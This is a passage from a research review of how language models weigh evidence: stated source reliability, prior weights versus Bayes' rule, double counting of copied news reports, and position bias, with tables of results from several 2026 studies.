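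The audit tested all four models without extended reasoning and used only one wording for the stated reliabilities. Ravikiran and Vohra also don't report how often a model switches to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence. GPT-5.4's 7 percent might therefore be mostly noise, though noise is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-32B's 27 percent.

Newer models seem more responsive to a source's stated accuracy. Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Anthropic's Claude 5 models, Opus and Sonnet, using the same three percentages in three wordings. The models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

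Their other results show that a low rate of switching isn't enough, because Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a suggestion from a source described as trustworthy 27 percent of the time. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 78 and 98 percent.

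### May a model doubt a stated reliability?

A sentence in a prompt can be false, and a model might reasonably discount it. Someone who reads that a predictor is right 5 percent of the time may suspect a mistake and fall back on what such predictors are usually like. If t is the reader's trust in the statement, r the stated reliability and d the reliability the reader would otherwise assume, then:

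reliability used = t × r + (1 − t) × d

With t at 0.5 and d at 60 percent, a source described as 5 percent reliable counts as 32.5 percent reliable. Guessing among four options would be right 25 percent of the time, so the reader should move slightly towards the source's answer. Doubt about the stated reliabilities can therefore justify responding less to differences between them, and even moving towards the answer of a source described as worse than guessing.

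The hint study shows how much doubt this would take. Matching the shifts at 5 and 95 percent requires a t of about 0.10 and a d of about 66 percent for Gemma, and a t of about 0.16 and a d of about 95 percent for Qwen. With these values, the formula also fits the shifts at 25, 50 and 75 percent fairly well, coming within 0.2 for both models.

It is much less convincing as a justification. Qwen would have to discount most of what the prompt states about the predictor, yet treat an unknown predictor as if it were right 95 percent of the time. The formula also implies that the shift always rises with the stated reliability, but both models shifted more at 1 percent than at 5 percent. That could be defended on the grounds that 1 percent is less believable, but the same defence doesn't work for moving towards the malicious actor's suggestion, which gives no reason to do so.

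Doubt about the stated percentages could explain GPT-5.4's results in the audit, since a model that dismissed all such claims would rarely switch at any percentage. But it doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B followed the source on more than a quarter of the questions.

Doubt about the records explains the history swap least well. The prompt gives eight checked cases for each source instead of a bare percentage, and the model is instructed to use only the supplied case. More importantly, the two sources differ only in their records. Doubting the records brings the two reliabilities closer together but doesn't make them equal, so even a model that trusts the records only slightly should prefer the source with the better record if nothing else favours either answer.

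But the trusted record from 10:00 may favour one of them. If a model assigns a probability above 80 percent to the binder still being in the place recorded at 10:00, a report worth 1.39 in log-odds can't change the answer, and a swap effect of zero is correct. The threshold is even lower if the model gives the two reports less weight because they only partly identify the binder.

This could explain Qwen3.8-27B's zero, since that model didn't respond to the added counts either. But it doesn't explain Qwen3.5-27B's behaviour, because restating the track records raised that model's swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points without making a binder any more likely to have moved.

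## Do models combine evidence as Bayes' rule would?

Models partly combine evidence as Bayes' rule would. When the source type and format stay the same, a weighted sum of log-odds often predicts a model's answers well, as it would if the model used a compensatory strategy. But the weights usually differ from those Bayes' rule requires. Models tend to give too little weight to their own priors, they often adopt answers they could have ruled out, and they weigh the same evidence differently when its format changes. Much of the effect of format disappears if a model first writes out the evidence and counts it.

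### The model's own belief as a source

A model usually has some idea of the answer before it receives any evidence. When asked to work out 4 × 28 + 15, it may assign a high probability to 127, the correct answer, and a lower one to 137. If a calculator tool then reports 137, Bayes' rule treats the model's initial belief as one more source and adds its log-odds to those of the report.

To test whether models do this, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* measures how probable a model considers each candidate answer, presents one of them as a tool's output or a user's message, and measures the probabilities again. The results approximately follow a simple law:

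final log-odds = prior weight × prior log-odds + shift

The log-odds compare the proposed answer with another answer, and the shift is the amount that the evidence adds in favor of the proposed answer. Bayes' rule requires a prior weight of 1, but the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in nine open-weight models doing multi-step arithmetic. Models may not always discount the prior, since the roughly constant log-odds shifts in the hint study by Guo and colleagues suggest a weight close to 1.

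Suppose that 127 and 137 are the only possible answers, and that the model assigns 127 nine times the probability of 137. Independent sources, each 80 percent reliable, then report 137 one after another, and each report has a log-odds weight of 1.39. The table gives the log-odds of 137 and, in brackets, its probability.

| | Prior weight 1 | Prior weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | −2.20 (10 percent) | −2.20 (10 percent) |
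| After one report | −0.81 (31 percent) | 0.51 (62 percent) |
| After two reports | 0.58 (64 percent) | 1.59 (83 percent) |
| After very many reports | no limit (approaches 100 percent) | 2.31 (91 percent) |

With a prior weight of 1, the model still gives 127 a higher probability than 137 after the first report. With a prior weight of 0.4, its initial log-odds for 137 over 127 are −0.88 instead of −2.20, and the same report makes 137 more probable.

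In all nine models, the prior weight was lower when the other answer came from a tool's output (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user's message (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, gave its initial belief a weight of 0.60 when the value came from a user and 0.00 when it came from a tool. A low prior weight could be sensible if a model is overconfident in its first guess, but a correction for overconfidence should not depend on who proposes the other answer.

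The shifts were also large, ranging from 7 to 36 depending on the model. A source that is right 90 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong numbers would justify a shift of 9.1. To justify a shift of 36, such a source would have to be wrong less than once in a trillion reports.

### Successive reports

A model starts each update from the belief that the previous message produced, so if it gives its prior a low weight, it also discounts what it has just learned. In the example, the first report moves the log-odds of 137 by 2.70 and the second by only 1.08, whereas Bayes' rule would add 1.39 each time.

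The experiments showed the same sub-additivity. A second message that agreed with the first had 39 to 71 percent less effect than the first, depending on the model. The law had predicted a reduction of 47 to 91 percent. Models largely ignored a message that exactly repeated an earlier one, which the law doesn't predict.

The law also implies that message order matters. Suppose the four reports in case A arrive in separate messages, and a model with a prior weight of 0.4 gives each report its correct shift. The model ends with a 70 percent probability of no if the 90 percent source comes first, and an 81 percent probability of yes if that source comes last. In the experiments, later messages had more influence, but the effect was smaller than the law predicts.

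### Why the same report helps weak models and harms strong ones

On problems that a model almost never solved alone, showing it a wrong answer close to the right one raised its accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 percent, perhaps because this narrowed the range of possible answers. On problems that a model could usually solve, the same kind of wrong answer reduced accuracy from 76 to 22 percent in one case and from 100 to 41 percent in another. Giving the prior a low weight does more harm when a model can usually solve the problem, because its prior log-odds then strongly favour the right answer.

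This is why a more competent model needs a more reliable source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* calculates the minimum reliability from three accuracies:

minimum reliability = (accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong report) ÷ (accuracy after a correct report − accuracy after a wrong report)

Suppose a strong model is right 80 percent of the time alone, 95 percent after a correct report and 40 percent after a wrong one. Reports then improve its accuracy only if the source is right more than 40/55, or about 73 percent, of the time. For a weak model whose corresponding accuracies are 10, 80 and 5 percent, the threshold is about 7 percent.

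An ideal Bayesian that knows how reliable a source is cannot expect to lose accuracy by consulting it, because it can keep its own answer whenever that answer remains more probable. The models lost accuracy on some problems. Llama-3.1-8B was up to 21 percentage points less accurate than a Bayesian with the same initial beliefs, and Gemma-4-31B up to 26. Still, when a source was right 80 percent of the time and nearly right otherwise, all nine models did better by always consulting it than by never consulting it.

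### Adopting answers that a model can reject

Checking a proposed answer also produces evidence, which a Bayesian would combine with the rest. The researchers tested this with logic puzzles in which a model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked in one pass through the clauses.

Twelve models were asked to solve puzzles after being shown an assignment that broke at least one clause. Each model adopted the invalid assignment 93 to 100 percent of the time. Yet eleven of the models rejected 90 to 100 percent of such assignments when they were asked separately whether the assignments were valid and could write out their working. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid assignment when solving, even though it rejected all of them when checking. Most of the puzzles had several valid solutions, but the models almost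 never offered an assignment other than the one they were shown.

This may be partly because the models didn't run the check. On related science problems, they could write up to 4,096 tokens before answering, but ten of the twelve typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it adopted wrong answers 45 percent of the time when it wrote least and 21 percent when it wrote most.

On arithmetic, a model's own judgement of whether a user's proposed value was correct had some influence on how far it shifted towards that value. The shift grew by 0.23 to 0.57 for each increase of 1 in the log-odds the model gave to the value being correct. Under Bayes' rule, it should grow by 1 if the model's judgement is well calibrated and adds independent information.

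### Where in the network it happens

To find where a proposed answer takes effect, the researchers replaced a model's internal activations with those from a run that showed a different number. Replacing the activations at the position of the proposed number had the larger effect on the answer until 79 percent of the way through the layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 81 percent in Qwen3-8B. After that, replacing them at the position where the model writes its answer had the larger effect.

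They also blocked Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the proposed number in layers 20 to 28 of 32, which brought the probability of that number close to its level before the evidence. The outside evidence therefore does not erase the model's initial belief. In seven models, blocking attention to the number in a similar band of layers removed 39 to 71 percent of the effect of seeing it.

A separate test looked at a quick check of whether a proposed number ends in the right digit. If the true answer is 127, for example, 137 passes and 138 fails. Simple classifiers could tell from the activations of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B whether a number passed. Pushing the activations along the corresponding direction raised Gemma's acceptance of proposed numbers from 37 to 53 percent but left Llama's answers unchanged. So Llama encodes the result of the check but doesn't use it, at least along the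 direction tested.

Llama's explanations also did not reveal what drove its answers. Before answering, it labeled the proposed number correct on 58 of 60 problems. When the researchers altered its activations so that it rejected the number every time, it labeled the number incorrect on all 60 after answering.

These interventions cover fewer models than the behavioural tests, and the activation tracing used problems where the model's answer had depended on which number was shown. The interventions identify where in the network the evidence has its influence, but they don't explain why the prior weight has the value it does.

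### Experiments borrowed from perception research

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* closely parallels Ernst and Banks's experiments on sight and touch, but tests models that read both text and images. Its benchmark, BayesBench, asks nine older models to estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. In the first three tasks, the models see a text version, an image, or both.

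The optimal reference averages the model's text-only and image-only estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. A second version first corrects systematic errors and allows for errors the two estimates share.

GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but combined the two sources poorly. In the maze task, its error was about 20 times as large with the image alone as with the text alone. If those errors are random, the image should get only about 1/400 of the weight, but it noticeably affected the combined estimates. GPT-5 Mini still had the highest total of the nine models on a separate score for adjusting in the right direction when conditions changed, such as when the image became blurred.

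Llama-4 Maverick did better than the optimal reference. This is possible because the reference combines only the model's two separate answers, while a model given both inputs can compare their details.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, studied questions with a choice between two answers. They gave four small models 2,765 questions with a passage supporting one answer and an image supporting another. They made the passage less reliable by replacing words and the image less reliable by blurring it. For each question they measured the log-odds of the two answers with neither source, with each source alone and with both, and fitted this model:

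log-odds with both = prior log-odds + text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence

The evidence from a source is the change in log-odds when the model sees that source alone. For independent sources, Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The table gives each weight as a range over three sets of questions. Its last three columns show how much of the variation in log-odds each rule explained on new questions with both sources degraded. A value of 1 in these columns would mean perfect prediction.

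| Model | Text weight | Image weight | Fitted weights | Both weights 1 | Stronger source alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.83–0.86 | 0.59–0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.43–0.54 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.70–0.77 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.46–0.60 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Barua and colleagues conclude that the models blend the two sources instead of following the stronger one. Their comparison slightly overstates the case for blending, because the rule that follows the stronger source had no weights to fit. When the sum had no fitted weights either, the stronger-source rule did only a little worse than the sum in three of the four models. There is better evidence that the models add the sources: letting the weight of one source depend on the strength of the other improved the predictions by at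 most 0.001. The fitted weights also predicted answers almost as well when the researchers hid parts of the image and made the passage vaguer instead.

The weights on the sources are all below 1, so each source counts for less in combination than it does alone. When the researchers also fitted a weight for the prior, it was 1.0 to 1.2 in three of the models, whereas the prior weights in arithmetic were low.

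Separating the weights from the evidence also helps explain why models often seem to favour text. On questions about real-world scenes, the undamaged text moved Qwen3.5-4B by 4.77 on average, and the image moved it by 1.65 in the other direction. The model gives the text a weight of 0.48 and the image a weight of 0.71, so the text contributes 2.27 and the image 1.17. The model therefore tends to follow the text even though it gives the image a higher weight.

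### Scientific evidence that arrives piece by piece

In these studies the evidence consists of single answers. Research results are harder to weigh, since their relevance varies and may be difficult to judge. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from published data on drug effects, gene-editing experiments and human genetics. A model reads a hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in certain cancer cells. It then sees up to 16 related results one at a time, and after each it states the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

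The researchers compared each change in a model's log-odds with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true after such changes. The slope of this relationship is 1 if the changes are the right size on average, and lower if the model overreacts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without reasoning, had a slope of 0.13. When it raised the odds of a hypothesis tenfold, the results justified only about a 1.35-fold increase. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also overreacted, but less.

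Training the Qwen model to state accurate probabilities raised its slope to 0.89, statistically compatible with 1. Another version of the trained model, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it as text, made the most accurate forecasts but had a slope of only 0.41. As in BayesBench, accuracy didn't guarantee that the model weighted each piece of evidence correctly.

Igoe and colleagues also tested directly whether the effects of evidence add. They compared the effect of a supporting and an opposing result shown together with the sum of their separate effects. In the untrained Qwen model without reasoning, the combined effect differed from the sum by a factor of 5.7 in the odds. In the trained versions that write out a probability, the difference was a factor of less than 1.3. Bayes' rule requires the effects to add only if the results are independent given the hypothesis,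 which may not be true of two experiments on the same gene. But a lack of independence is a hard way to explain a factor of 5.7, because the effects were close to additive in the better-calibrated versions.

### Equal beliefs, different amounts of evidence

A stated probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Two people can both give a coin a 50 percent chance of heads, one after seeing one head in two tosses and the other after seeing 20 in 40. If both started out considering every bias equally likely, and the next 16 tosses include 12 heads, the first should move to 70 percent and the second only to 57 percent.

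In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters gave to earlier evidence. They showed each model either a full record of coin tosses or a summary of the same counts, then added 16 new tosses. They calculated how many new tosses the earlier evidence was worth from how far the model's estimate moved. A Bayesian would give 64 earlier tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether the earlier tosses were listed in full or summarized.

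The models weighed 64 tosses as if they were 20 to 53 tosses when given a record and 9 to 151 when given a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on the wording of the question. Qwen3.5-397B treated a summary of 64 tosses as 9 tosses when asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and as 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss. Some proprietary models came closer to 64. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 valued both forms at 58 to 66, although Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. GPT-6 Sol valued the record at 67 to 72 but the summary at 39 to 49.

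Li and colleagues propose that models reread the text each time they answer instead of keeping a running count of the evidence. Their tests with reasoning support this. When three Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old and new counts and added them, and the 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67 in both forms. When a model miscounted, its answer usually followed the wrong count. If an agent replaces its history with a summary, the summary can therefore preserve its current answer but change how easily new evidence overturns it.

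Reasoning produced less agreement when the earlier evidence was a claim instead of a set of tosses. In the prompt, a source that was accurate either 95 or 55 percent of the time reported a particular probability of heads. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers in which the written reasoning applied each rule after the model saw the new tosses.

| Rule | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.5-122B |
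|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the tosses | 54 | 26 | 43 |
| Average the claim and the tosses, weighted by the source's accuracy | 21 | 10 | 47 |
| Work out how likely the source is to be right, given the tosses | 18 | 46 | 6 |
| Treat the claim as a number of earlier tosses | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Keep the claimed probability | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The rule used to combine the evidence can change whether heads or tails seems more likely. Suppose the source is accurate 95 percent of the time and reports a 25 percent chance of heads, but 12 of the 16 new tosses are heads. The tosses alone give a 72 percent chance of heads. Averaging by accuracy gives 27 percent, because the source keeps its 95 percent weight even though the tosses contradict it. If every bias is equally likely when the source is wrong, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the source is right from 95 to about 1 percent, and the estimate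 is again 72 percent.

Here Bayes' rule does not amount to adding up evidence with fixed weights, because the tosses are also evidence about the source. When a source's reliability is in doubt, a model that gives that source less weight after contradictory evidence may be following Bayes' rule more closely than one that keeps the weights fixed.

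## Do models count copies as separate evidence?

Many models count copies as separate evidence, especially small and older models. They accept a claim far more often when the same report appears several times, and some do so even when the prompt states that the repeats come from one source. The strongest recent models can calculate almost exactly how much weight dependent reports deserve if the prompt gives the necessary probabilities. Telling models to count each source once corrects some of them but makes others discard real evidence.

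### What agreement is worth when sources share errors

Independent sources that agree can only be wrong if each has made its own mistake, while a single mistake is enough if they share a source of error. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two reports that both say yes, each right 70 percent of the time, when yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the reports are independent, the posterior probability of yes is 84.5 percent. If the second is a copy of the first, it stays at 70 percent. A rule that uses only the reports and their reliability must give the same answer in both cases, and even the best compromise is off by about 7 percentage points in each.

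Most real dependence lies between these extremes. A formula from survey sampling converts k dependent reports into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of reports = k / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. The k reports count as k independent reports if ρ is 0, and as one if ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.6, three reports count as 3/2.2, or 1.36. Adding more reports helps little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

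Bara shows that the formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors that are equally large and equally correlated. For yes/no reports it is an approximation, but it shows roughly how little dependence can change an answer. Suppose a 90 percent source reports yes and three 75 percent sources report no. The odds are 9 to 1 for the 90 percent source and 3 to 1 for each 75 percent source, so two independent 75 percent sources would balance the 90 percent source, and three would outweigh it. By the formula, the three are worth less than two independent sources once ρ exceeds 0.25. Above that point, take-the-best gives the right answer, and a weighted sum that treats the sources as independent gives the wrong one.

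Several copies of one model that read the same document also share errors. Bara had a small language model estimate fictional companies' revenue from short memos, then combined the estimates as if they were independent. With one estimate per memo, the calculated 95 percent intervals contained the true revenue 94 percent of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, they contained it only 26 percent of the time. The estimates shared the memo's own error and much of the misreading, since the model's reading errors had a correlation of about 0.72. With these figures, the formula treats the 32 estimates as equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

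Bara cites experiments in which Enke and Zimmermann found that people, too, systematically double count information from a common source (*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, 2019).

Copies are common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English articles for near-copies and linked 18.9 percent of them to an article from another outlet. Most of the matches they checked were wire stories, syndicated pieces or articles shared by newspapers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because their sample included only about 28 percent of the full collection and so missed many matching articles.

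### One government table against two social-media tables

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examined whether models still prefer a good source when a weaker source's claim appears twice. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables about the same fictional person, building or other entity, and the tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers first recorded the probability of each answer without any sources. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the probabilities moved, averaging over both orders of the tables.

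The models largely agreed on a ranking, with government agencies first, newspapers second, and individual people and social-media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Schuster and colleagues present the ranking as a description of the models and don't claim that any single ranking is right for every question.

They then set one government table against a social-media claim and added support for the claim in three ways. The results table shows how far each addition moved the models' preferences, on average, compared with a single table from one user.

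| Support for the social-media answer | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.90 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |
| One table that names two users | 6.17 |

With two tables from two users, all 13 models preferred the social-media answer. When a single table named both users, the models still preferred the government's answer.

The models were largely reacting to repeated text, although the first result looks compensatory because two weaker sources together outweigh a stronger one. A model that added up sources would respond to the number of users, but these models responded mainly to the number of tables. A second user added only about 4 points when the table appeared twice either way, and about 6 points when it appeared once.

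Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, so the 30-point shift is an error however the sources should be ranked. The shift for two users is harder to judge, because it isn't clear from the prompt whether they learned the fact separately. Identical tables could even suggest that one user copied the other.

Schuster and colleagues compare the result to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after seeing it before.

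Schuster and colleagues tried two remedies. They first instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and to disregard simple repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues' second remedy was to fine-tune Gemma-3-4B on 1,500 conflicts, training it to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. They combined this with a prompt to consider credibility. When a government table competed with tables that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. Against social-media tables, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the government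 rose from 3.4 to 9.1. The correction carried over to new types of source, since the training conflicts had used only newspapers and individual people.

### Reprints, outlets and wording

Exact duplicates in a table are easy to delete, but copied news often appears under another outlet's name or in new words. Metales and colleagues varied the outlet name and the wording separately. They showed four models reports of 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model accepted.

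| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
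| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

The models couldn't know anything about invented people, and they accepted true and false claims about them at nearly the same rates, so accepting a false claim isn't itself a mistake here. Models double count if they accept a claim more often after reading three copies of a report than after reading one.

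Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 clearly counted copies as separate evidence, and a note that the reports shared a source made no significant difference to either model. Llama responded to the number of outlets, since three copies from one outlet had no more effect on it than a single report. Phi-4 responded to both the number of outlets and repetition. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so copies could have little further effect.

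Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't respond significantly to identical copies, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. Different wording is weak evidence of separate reporting, because a language model can reword an article in seconds. The note then made Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrect. Its acceptance fell to zero, and it also rejected every true claim. Acceptance should have stayed near 64 percent, because three reprints contain the same evidence as one report.

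Adding more copies sometimes reduced acceptance. When the number of identical reports rose from three to ten, acceptance fell from 71 to 44 percent in Llama and from 90 to 50 percent in Phi-4. Neither adding up the reports nor relying only on the best one would produce this drop.

### Two speakers with one observation or two

Some newer models respond much more to where a report comes from than to how often it appears. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes a series of cases that changes one feature at a time. The first step repeats a report, the second has another speaker pass on the same observation, and the third gives that speaker a separate observation. Each step's effect is the change, in percentage points, in how often a model chooses the reported answer.

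| Model | Repeating the report | Another speaker, same observation | Separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

The first two steps add no evidence, so they should have no effect. Their effects were close to zero for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, which both responded strongly to a separate observation even though they made little use of the sources' track records. Claude Opus 4.7 double counted. The first two steps moved it by 27 points in total, as much as the separate observation did. GPT-6 Sol chose an answer less often after the report supporting it was repeated, although repetition is not evidence against a claim.

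The models had an advantage here that readers of real documents usually lack, because the prompt identified the original observation behind each message.

Zhang and colleagues' rule for weighing evidence includes a warning against treating repeated reports as independent. Adding the rule to the ledger of facts raised the effect of a separate observation by 19 to 22 points in three Qwen models. A plain restatement of the facts lowered the effect by 14 to 21 points compared with the original prompt. The same restatement also made the two larger models rely more on track records, so a prompt that strengthens the use of one cue can weaken the use of another.

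### Reports that are partly dependent

Between a copy and a separate observation there are reports that share some of their errors. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, wrote a program that produces such reports and calculates the exact posterior. It generates each case as follows:

1. Draw a hidden answer, yes or no.
2. Give each of two sources a value that matches the answer with a fixed probability. The two sources err independently.
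3. Produce three reports from each source, each with a fixed chance of reversing the source's value.

Every report is right 65 percent of the time, but the errors can come from the sources or from the reporting. If they all come from the reporting, the reports are independent. If they all come from the sources, the three reports from each source are copies. Shao and colleagues measure dependence by the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source.

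The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source count as evidence, where one independent report counts as 1. The last row gives the posterior probability of the reported answer if yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

| Dependence | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source is right (percent) | 100 | 75 | 69 | 65 |
| Report reverses the source (percent) | 35 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
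| Exact worth of three agreeing reports | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Worth by the effective-number formula | 3.00 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Posterior (percent) | 86 | 74 | 69 | 65 |

The formula overstates the evidence at the two intermediate levels. In the example with one 90 percent source against three 75 percent sources, the formula gives a break-even correlation of 0.25, but the same kind of exact calculation gives about 0.16.

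Dependence reduces only the value of agreement. If a source's reports split two to one, they are together worth exactly one report at any level of dependence below 1, just as if they were independent, because the probabilities of a reversal cancel out of the calculation.

Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 of these cases, with all the probabilities and the source of every report. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol stated a probability within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but one or two cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. At full dependence, it weighted three copies as if they were 2.91 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave agreeing reports too little weight, and in about half of the cases it repeated the prior probability.

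The near-perfect scores depended partly on the numbers in the prompt. In a follow-up with 998 cases, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words and left out the probabilities for the sources and reversals. Opus then matched the exact posterior in 319 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 for both models before. People who give a model real documents will seldom have those probabilities.

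### Telling a model to count each source once

Shao and colleagues also tested a common remedy for double counting. They told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. That instruction is right for copies, but if the six reports are independent, it discards four of them.

The table shows why the instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. Each figure is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the exact posterior, so lower is better.

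| Dependence | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku without the instruction | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
| Haiku with the instruction | 0.0434 | 0.0251 | 0.0126 | 0.0010 |
| Following the rule exactly | 0.0441 | 0.0230 | 0.0123 | 0 |

Haiku followed the instruction closely, so it made the rule's errors instead of its own. This made its answers worse when the reports were nearly independent and better when they were nearly copies.

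Opus and Sol had almost no error without the instruction, so it could only make them worse. They followed it every time, and their error on independent reports rose to 0.044, the largest increase among the models. Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction, and did so less often than any other model, but it was the only one to improve on independent reports. Its error fell from 0.0789 to 0.0648 because it relied less on the prior and more on the reports. Testing whether a model follows such an instruction is therefore a poor way to decide whether to use the instruction.

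Which report is kept also matters. When a source's reports split two to one, the earliest is in the minority a third of the time. Counting each source once by its majority avoids this and lowers the calculated error on independent reports from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues haven't yet tested an instruction to count sources this way.

A milder note than the count-once instruction explained that copies add nothing and that the value of different reports from one source depends on how they arose. This note barely affected the models that already weighed the reports well, but it reduced Haiku's error on copies by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction.

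Information about sources can also weaken the effect of evidence that really is separate. Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Copies or Sources?*, which measures how models combine restated reports from other AI agents. According to Shao and colleagues, statements about the sources could reduce the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

### Removing copies before the model reads them

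Software can remove copies from the prompt, as an alternative to asking the model to discount them. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which each false claim arrived as one report and ten copies. They compared showing a model all the reports with showing it only one from each group of detected copies. Across the four models, showing one report per group reduced the share of false claims accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and the share of true claims accepted by no more than 4.2 points.

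Finding the copies is the hard part. A text-matching program detected 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded. A second program checked whether the later article contained names, dates or figures missing from the earlier one. It detected 81 to 91 percent of the reworded articles, but only 17 percent of natural cases in which two outlets had drawn on the same source. Journalists who rewrite a press release usually add details of their own, so the resulting articles are only partly dependent, and keeping just one could discard evidence.

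Bara found a similar weakness in a program that grouped reports by how closely their text matched. Changing how the reports were written altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of underlying documents altered it by only 0.04.

*Split the Labor* (2026) proposes combining the reports outside the model by summing log-odds, but this sum is exact only for conditionally independent sources, so the problem remains. Removing copies doesn't help against outlets that coordinate a false claim and write it up separately, because there is no copied text to find.

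## How much do position and surface features decide?

In some models, moving a report from one end of the evidence to the other changes choices by about 40 percentage points, while in others it changes almost nothing. Some models favour the first text and others the last. Larger models and models that reason before answering tend to be less sensitive to position, though there are exceptions. Small models also rely on surface features, such as how famous something is, even when better information is available. Several open-weight models prefer to cite documents in the language of the question.

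### When order is evidence

Preferring an earlier document can be reasonable, because search results usually come sorted. Suppose that when a search engine's top two results disagree, the higher one is right 60 percent of the time, and that the ranking errs independently of the sources. A higher rank then has a log-odds weight of 0.41. That is enough to decide between two equally reliable sources, but not enough to outweigh the difference of 1.35 between a source that is right 90 percent of the time and one that is right 70 percent of the time. If someone shuffles the results, the weight of rank drops to zero.

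Training a model to ignore position can therefore involve trade-offs. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) reports such trade-offs for a method that reduces position bias in models that re-sort search results. It compares passages in the search engine's order, which usually puts relevant ones near the top, with passages in random order.

### Event time against text order

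Zhang and colleagues varied both event time and text order in their scenarios to compare the two. The reports give a different place from the trusted 10:00 record. They describe either 08:00 or 12:00 and appear either before or after the record in the prompt. The question is still about 14:00, so a report about 12:00 may justify a different answer, but a report about 08:00 is out of date.

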